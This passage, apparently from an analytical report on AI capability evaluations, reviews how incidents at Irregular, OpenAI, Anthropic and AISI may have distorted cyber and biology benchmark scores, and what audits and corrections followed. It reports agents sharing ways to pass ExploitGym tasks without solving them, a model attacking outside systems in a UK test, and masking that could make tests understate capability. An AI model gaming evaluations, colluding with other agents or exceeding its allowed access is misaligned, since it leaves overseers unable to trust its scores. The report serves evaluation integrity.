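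Irregular's results are harder to judge because neither Irregular nor its customers have published how many successful runs used the open internet connection. Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours, and includes an older model as a baseline. If both models had the same connection, comparing them would cancel out part of any inflation in their scores, but not all of it if the newer model was better at finding answers, as happened on the coding benchmarks.

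Anthropic initially dated its earliest incident to April 2026, but then found a fourth from January. Any score from Irregular's scenarios in the first half of 2026 therefore needs the same check.

OpenAI's ExploitGym scores have several faults. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* describes the benchmark as 869 tasks that each require a model to take control of a program through a specified real vulnerability. Some of these vulnerabilities don't allow that, so their tasks can't be solved as set. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, shared information that evaluators had meant to keep separate, including ways to pass without solving the task.

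OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, the 1,200 made up no more than 6% of them, but the error in the score could be larger because that figure excludes any agents that found shortcuts without contacting the others. The runs also may not have been independent, in which case the usual margin of error would be too narrow. Correcting the score would require leaving out the impossible tasks and establishing how the models obtained each pass on the rest.

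OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A wrong score for that prototype may not have influenced any product decision. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also run in those experiments, so its ExploitGym results from that period need checking too. Communicating agents did not affect other developers' results, but the impossible tasks lower everyone's scores.

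In biology, whether the questions were published is a better guide to which results to discount than whether the model had a browser. A score on public questions can still be accepted if someone has checked it, as OpenAI did by also running deep research on ProtocolQA without browsing. Among the uplift trials, the Active Site result can be accepted because leakage was too small to explain it.

### Audits and corrections since August 2026

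Several organisations have promised audits that could change these verdicts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that by August AISI had scanned about 40,000 historical transcripts, containing almost four million messages, for behaviour like that in the July incident. Such an audit could find runs in which a model attacked an outside system, but it might miss runs in which a model read a walkthrough or gave up because of a broken prompt.

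AISI has made more progress on future tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its evaluations under tighter controls, after a pause in the riskiest cyber tests. AISI has also released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Other evaluators could use it to re-examine old results if they kept the records.

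In August, Irregular promised a white paper on testing practices and said its own audit was still in progress. The white paper does not appear to have been published by early December. A set of best practices would not establish whether the earlier scores are valid unless Irregular also reported how many runs had used the open connection.

METR has several separate pieces of work on these incidents. Its investigation with Redwood Research, published in August, examined the behaviour of OpenAI's agents and did not recalculate ExploitGym scores. In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI said in August that it was working out the scope of a METR review of its own case. Findings from the Anthropic and AISI reviews do not appear to have been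 published yet.

METR did publish a different assessment of Anthropic in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Masking could undermine a conclusion of this kind if it made Anthropic's tests understate what its models can do.

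Developers have mostly checked their own evaluations for harm rather than for effects on scores. Anthropic, for example, audited its records for CyberGym and ExploitBench, two benchmarks in its Mythos 5 system card, specifically for signs of harm. OpenAI said it would review how it and outside testers agree on scope and internet access, which should help with later evaluations.

No developer appears to have issued a corrected system card for the affected cyber tests since August, though developers have corrected other results before. OpenAI lowered o3's ProtocolQA score in a later report, and Anthropic revised two scores from search evaluations in its Opus 4.6 system card. Anthropic's correction is the better example because it gave the old and new scores and explained which questions Anthropic had rerun.

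### Where old scores still matter

Many of the older decisions now have little practical effect because newer models are far more capable. In the 2024 joint test, o1 could find and exploit vulnerabilities only up to the apprentice level. AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Correcting o1's score by a few points would not change what safeguards a current model needs.

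Many older biology results also matter little for current decisions. OpenAI began applying its "High" safeguards with ChatGPT agent in 2025, and by mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had outscored every human expert who took SecureBio's World-Class Bio test. A developer deciding how to protect a new model gains little from knowing whether OpenAI's earlier deep research model was slightly closer to the High threshold than OpenAI had thought.

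ProtocolQA is an exception, because GPT-6 Astra is still below OpenAI's indicative threshold on it. Astra scored 41%, slightly lower than the 43% that OpenAI first reported for o3 more than a year earlier, in April 2025. Astra's refusals explain part of the difference, and o3's corrected score is lower than 43%, so the correction may reveal a modest improvement that the original scores did not show.

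Old scores are now mainly useful for showing trends, which evaluators use to predict when models will reach the next threshold and to judge odd results. METR relied on past trends when its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed. Progress looks faster than it was when an old score understates ability or a new one overstates it. The reverse errors make progress look slower, which could leave a developer with too little time to prepare safeguards.

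Changes in testing conditions can have the same effect without any unintended access. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run on its practitioner and expert tasks, compared with 2.5 million on the easier ones. If the older models that failed the expert tasks had a lower limit, part of the rise to 73% came from the higher limit. The higher limit is unlikely to explain all of such a large rise, but a smaller rise could easily be misleading.

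Evaluators can check a trend by rerunning an older model under the new conditions, as OpenAI did when it tested o3 and o4-mini alongside ChatGPT agent on its new hacking challenges. Once a model is no longer available, its stored transcripts may be the only way to correct its score, so evaluators should keep transcripts for longer than the release decision requires.
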